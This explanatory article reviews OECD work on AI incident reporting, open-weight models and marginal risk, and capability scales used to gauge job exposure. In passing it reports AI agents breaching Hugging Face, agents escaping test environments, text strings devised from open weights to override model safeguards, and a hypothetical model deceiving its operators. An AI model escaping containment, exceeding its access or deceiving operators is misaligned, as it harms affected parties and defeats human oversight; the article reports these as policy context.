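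But Wei and Heim would keep some reporting voluntary. Mandates usually cover severe harm, which is rare, while near misses may be up to 300 times as common and can reveal the same faults. People report their own near misses more readily when they don't fear punishment. The model is American aviation's voluntary system, which is run by NASA rather than the regulator. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally can't use them for enforcement. The system has received over two million reports since 1975.

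A railway version of that system did much worse, with only 23 of 800 companies taking part. AI may resemble the railways more than aviation, since developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share details of their models. Unless the law requires them to report, the companies with the most to disclose can stay out.

Wei and Heim also find that a single reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability. The OECD's form is meant for both voluntary and mandatory reporting, but its required fields include the submitter's role, email address and affiliation. An engineer reporting a fault at their own company would want a firm promise of confidentiality before giving those details.

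The OECD replies that the framework standardises the data in a report and leaves the law to each country. Perset and colleagues describe it as a complement to national rules, and a government can make more fields compulsory or ask developers for extra information. This addresses the thin mandatory section, since a country could require the product's name and version. It doesn't address missing reports, because if few countries oblige companies to report, a shared format will mostly organise what journalists already know.

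### Uptake by late 2026

The OECD proposed in the framework paper to test the form by opening AIM to outside submissions, and it repeated the plan in the blog post. In early December 2026 it was still developing that process. AIM's page was still labelled "beta" and described AIM as an "automated media discourse monitor". AIM's search filters use many of the framework's categories, such as business function and level of autonomy, so language models are completing parts of the form from news articles. The OECD also plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would help with cases like the wrongful arrest.

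The clearest official take-up is in the EU. In draft guidance on reporting serious incidents under the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) said it sought to align with the OECD framework "wherever possible", but it did not adopt the framework's 29 criteria. The draft applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit. The law firm A&O Shearman pointed out that it excludes general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose providers have separate reporting duties.

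Those models caused the best-known case of 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. Herbosch argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the EU's rules covered this incident but might not cover future ones.

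GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. The OECD's definitions have covered all of these since 2024, so lawmakers who want broader reporting duties can use definitions that are already agreed. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases.

The blog post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* cites an October AIM entry on agents escaping their test environments. Because AIM monitors news, it could record the recent cases only after researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved had made them public. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic directly about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

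## Degrees of openness and levels of capability

In 2025 the blog also presented two pieces of work that replace yes-or-no questions with graded answers. The first question is whether an AI model is open, but a developer can publish some parts of a model and withhold others. The second is whether AI can do a job, but most jobs draw on several abilities, and AI is better at some than at others.

### Why "open source" fits AI badly

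The agreed definition of "open source" dates from 1998 and was written for software. Source code is the instructions a programmer wrote, and an open-source licence lets anyone run, study, change and share it. An AI model has more parts. The OECD's *AI openness*, a blog post of 28 August 2025, groups them into code, documentation and data, and counts the model's weights as data.

| Part | Examples | What outsiders can do with it |
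|---|---|---|
| Code | Training, evaluation and inference code | See how the developer built and tested the model, and run it if they also have the weights |
| Documentation | Model cards, data cards, test results | Compare the developer's claims with their own tests |
| Training data | Text, images and other material | Look for private, biased or copyrighted content |
| Weights | The numbers a model learns in training | Run the model on their own machines and retrain it for new purposes |

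Model weights are produced by training, not written by people. The OECD report behind the post, *AI openness* (2025), therefore calls it misleading to describe weights as open source.

Weights matter most in practice. If a developer publishes a model's weights and architecture but keeps its inference code (the code that runs the model) private, other programmers can write their own. Outsiders who have the code but not the weights must train the model again, and few organisations have enough computing power to do that for an advanced model. The OECD chose to focus on "open-weight" models, meaning foundation models (models adaptable to many tasks) whose weights anyone can download.

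Many open-weight models are still fairly closed. The OECD illustrates this with a framework from the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. The framework lists 17 components of a complete release and sorts models into three classes. The lowest class requires the architecture, the weights and basic documentation. The middle one adds the code for training, testing and running the model, along with key datasets. The highest also requires the raw training data, a full research paper, logs and intermediate versions of the model.

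Meta called its Llama models open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the 1998 definition of the term, objected because Meta's licence restricted how people could use them. The OECD left licences out of its analysis because it considered them too legally complex.

The G7's digital ministers (2026) covered them the following May. Their statement, which also calls openness "a spectrum", has four tiers. The top two require an open-source licence, the training code, and either the full training data or, where it can't be shared, a detailed description of it. The third, "open weights", requires only the weights and the code to run them, under an open-source licence. A model whose licence limits its use falls into the fourth, "weights available". The OECD's term covers the lower two tiers.

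The distinction matters to a company that wants to build a product, but much less to anyone worried about misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. A developer has little means of enforcing such a ban on someone who already has the file.

### Over half the models on sale

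The OECD found that about 55% of commercially available foundation models were open-weight in April 2025. The figure comes from AIKoD (AI Knowledge on Demand), an experimental database that OECD staff compile from the public websites of cloud companies. In May 2025 it covered 51 companies in 11 countries.

This share counts every model on sale equally, whether it has a dozen customers or millions, so it shows that buyers have plenty of open-weight models to choose from but not how often they choose them. AIKoD also leaves out versions that other developers have retrained, and the OECD warns that it may miss new providers and those in countries with restricted access, such as China.

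It is also going out of date quickly. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counted 453 active text models in April 2026, up from 22 in January 2024.

### Marginal risk

The report lists benefits and risks of releasing a model's weights. Outside researchers can examine the model thoroughly, hospitals can use it without sending patient data to a vendor, and small firms can build on it cheaply. But users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. To weigh these benefits and risks, the OECD recommends assessing marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what closed models and existing tools such as search engines already make possible. It recommends assessing benefits the same way.

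The result of the comparison can vary greatly by type of harm, which a single verdict on open-weight models would obscure. The report cites research linking the release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion to a significant rise in child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. It calls the evidence on biological and chemical weapons inconclusive.

Choosing a baseline for marginal risk is difficult. According to the OECD post, marginal risk may be relatively small if closed commercial systems already offer the same capabilities. That holds only if criminals can use those systems for the same purpose. A company that runs a closed model can refuse requests, inspect customers' retraining data, and close accounts, so two models with the same capabilities can carry different risks. An open model can also make closed ones less safe, because researchers have used open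 weights to devise strings of text that override the safeguards of both.

The post itself raises another objection. If developers keep comparing new models with more permissive baselines, tolerance for harm can slowly rise, which the OECD calls the "boiling frog" effect. Suppose a government accepts any release that adds no more than 10% to the existing risk. Ten releases that each add 10% would all pass, but together they would raise the risk to about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1^10). The OECD proposes making marginal assessment part of a broader risk-management strategy but doesn't specify one. One way to stop the drift would be a fixed capability threshold, which doesn't move with the baseline.

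Whether a model's hacking ability looks reduced or increased depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer removes cyberattack material from a model's training data before publishing the weights, and this cuts the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. If the developer's previous open-weight model scored 30%, the new model scores 10 points lower than it would have without the removal, but 50 points higher than the previous model.

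The 10-point drop is evidence that the precaution worked, but it doesn't measure marginal risk, because the public never had access to the more dangerous version. The new model scores 50 points higher than the previous one. Closed models may be just as good at hacking, but their owners can monitor customers. The fairest comparison is with the open-weight models that anyone can already download. If the best of those scores 40%, the new model is a substantial gain for an attacker who wants a model that nobody can monitor.

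Removing such material may have only a limited effect because, as the OECD report notes, attacking software closely resembles ordinary software engineering. A model that programs well will already have many of the skills, and a user with the weights can train it further. Developers of the next open-weight model could also cite the 80% as their baseline.

Özcan and colleagues would require developers to show credible evidence that they can manage the risks before releasing weights. They note that no common standard exists, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly criticizes developers that set their own release tests, calling such a test a "moving target" with no external oversight. The OECD's approach has the same weakness unless someone other than the developer chooses the baseline.

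### A paper on benefits alone

The OECD's next major paper on the subject, *Benefits of AI openness*, covers only the benefits and leaves risks to future research. France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, requested it. According to Digital Watch's summary, *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*, open models reach about 90% of the performance of closed ones at launch, often at a much lower price. The OECD also found a statistically significant link between open-source AI activity and economic growth in 33 countries.

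The growth result is weak evidence for releasing weights. The OECD measured openness by contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and countries with thriving technology industries may have both more contributors and faster growth. The performance figure is more informative, but it also applies to misuse, because a fraudster could get 90% of the performance as cheaply as a small business could.

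A single discussion paper can reasonably leave out risks. The problem is that the G7 ministers then cited the paper's benefits in their May statement and left risks such as malicious use to "future work", nine months after the OECD had published a report describing many of them.

### Nine abilities, five levels

The capability scales came from the OECD's AI and Future of Skills team, part of its education research centre, rather than from GPAI. The team's colleagues run PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds. *From PISA to AI*, the June 2025 post that introduced the scales, describes the long-term aim as "a PISA for AI".

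The team wanted to make test results meaningful to people outside computer science, because a labour minister can learn very little from a score of 0.893 on a technical benchmark. A group of 30 AI researchers, psychologists, labour economists and assessment specialists linked benchmarks to nine human abilities and described five levels of each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The experts used their judgement where no good test existed, as for much of social interaction and creativity. Another 25 researchers reviewed the work in late 2024.

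The OECD published these ratings as a beta version. They describe the best systems of November 2024.

| Ability | Level | Main limits at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Weak analytical reasoning and invented facts |
| Creativity | 3 | Language models reached only level 2 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No learning in real time |
| Vision | 3 | Trouble with large changes in lighting or objects |
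| Problem solving | 2 | Language models were too brittle |
| Social interaction | 2 | Chatbots had no body, and social robots had only basic problem-solving skills |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Difficulty judging their own knowledge |
| Manipulation | 2 | Needed controlled surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Unreliable at tasks with several steps |

Each rating is for the best kind of system for that ability, so no single system had all nine. The example for creativity is AlphaZero, a 2017 program that found surprising strategies in games such as chess. The level 2 rating for problem solving is for symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules and are superhuman at narrow jobs such as planning deliveries. The post put language models at level 1 on that scale.

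That low rating is inconsistent with the one for language. Language models sometimes hallucinate, or invent facts. They received a 3 on the language scale despite this, because they had most of the other abilities at that level. On the problem-solving scale they met some of the requirements for level 3 but received a 1, and hallucination was a main reason. The OECD accepts that it may need to treat hallucination more consistently across the scales.

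The clustering at levels 2 and 3 also results partly from how the scales were designed. The experts generally put what AI had already achieved on the lower levels and what remained difficult on levels 4 and 5. A 3 out of 5 therefore doesn't mean that AI has 60% of a human ability, and the post's conclusion that AI was "well behind humans across all scales" depends partly on where the experts set the boundaries between levels.

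### Ratings that no longer hold

Later systems clearly perform above the level 1 rating given to language models for problem solving. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, which was enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and the human graders would have deducted marks for an invented step, so the earlier criticism that the models are brittle no longer justifies the bottom rating. The experts' criticism of analytical reasoning on the language scale is also out of date.

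It is less clear how far the ratings should rise. The OECD describes an AI at level 3, the middle of the problem-solving scale, as strong in science, medicine and engineering but limited in social and ethical reasoning, so level 3 is a sensible minimum. A mathematical proof is not evidence for level 4, because the OECD's example of that level involves working out why particular pupils in a classroom are struggling.

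Another reason for caution is that the scales require consistent performance. Solving five contest problems is evidence that a model can reason well, but not that it will do so every time. The olympiad is also irrelevant to the scales for vision, manipulation and robotics.

The OECD also proposes level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. This is clearer than most definitions, but it could reassure governments too much. A model could score low on the physical scales, such as handling objects, and still be able to break into a power station's computers or deceive its operators.

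### From levels to jobs

To apply the scales to work, the OECD compares the level that a job needs with the level AI has reached. It uses O*NET, an American database of about 900 occupations. Experts judge the levels for a sample of jobs and tasks, and statistical methods and AI extend their judgements to the rest. The OECD's example is a teacher who adapts lessons to pupils with different needs:

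| Ability | Level needed | AI's 2024 rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The last row shows the problem with combining the best ratings from different systems. A school would use a language model to adapt lessons, not a program for planning deliveries, so by the 2024 ratings the real gap was 3. Even when the gap is small on every scale, there may be no single product that can do the whole job.

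The OECD turned this method into its AI Exposure Measure, published on 26 May 2026. The OECD calculates an AI Capability Gap index for each occupation, which is lower when AI is closer to the capabilities the work requires. Office and administrative support had the lowest index of any major group, at 0.8, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026). Production work followed at 2.0. Law and teaching both scored 5.8, and community and social service had the widest gap, at 6.4.

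A low index does not mean that people will lose their jobs. The outcome also depends on costs, regulation and what employers and societies choose to do, as Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* explains. Jeffrey Roach, chief economist at LPL Financial, made a similar point about demand. He said that medical imaging centres were hiring because AI had made scans cheaper and more people wanted them, while demand for bookkeepers was falling.

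The low figure for production work is surprising given other research. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the International Labour Organization, finds that recent measures based on AI's capabilities tend to show the highest exposure in "brain work", including analytical and managerial jobs. One likely reason is that the OECD compares whole profiles of abilities. A lawyer may hand a lot of reading and drafting to AI, but the total gap stays wide because the job still needs high levels of judgement and social understanding. A factory job can have a narrow gap because employers can standardise the surroundings.

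The age of the ratings may also contribute. The OECD had promised to update them at the beginning of 2026, but in June the page for its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project listed the Exposure Measure and no new edition of the indicators. InvestmentNews reported that if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, exposure would spread to computing and mathematics, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. AI has probably risen by at least one level in problem solving since November 2024. If the measure still uses the old ratings, it understates those occupations' exposure.
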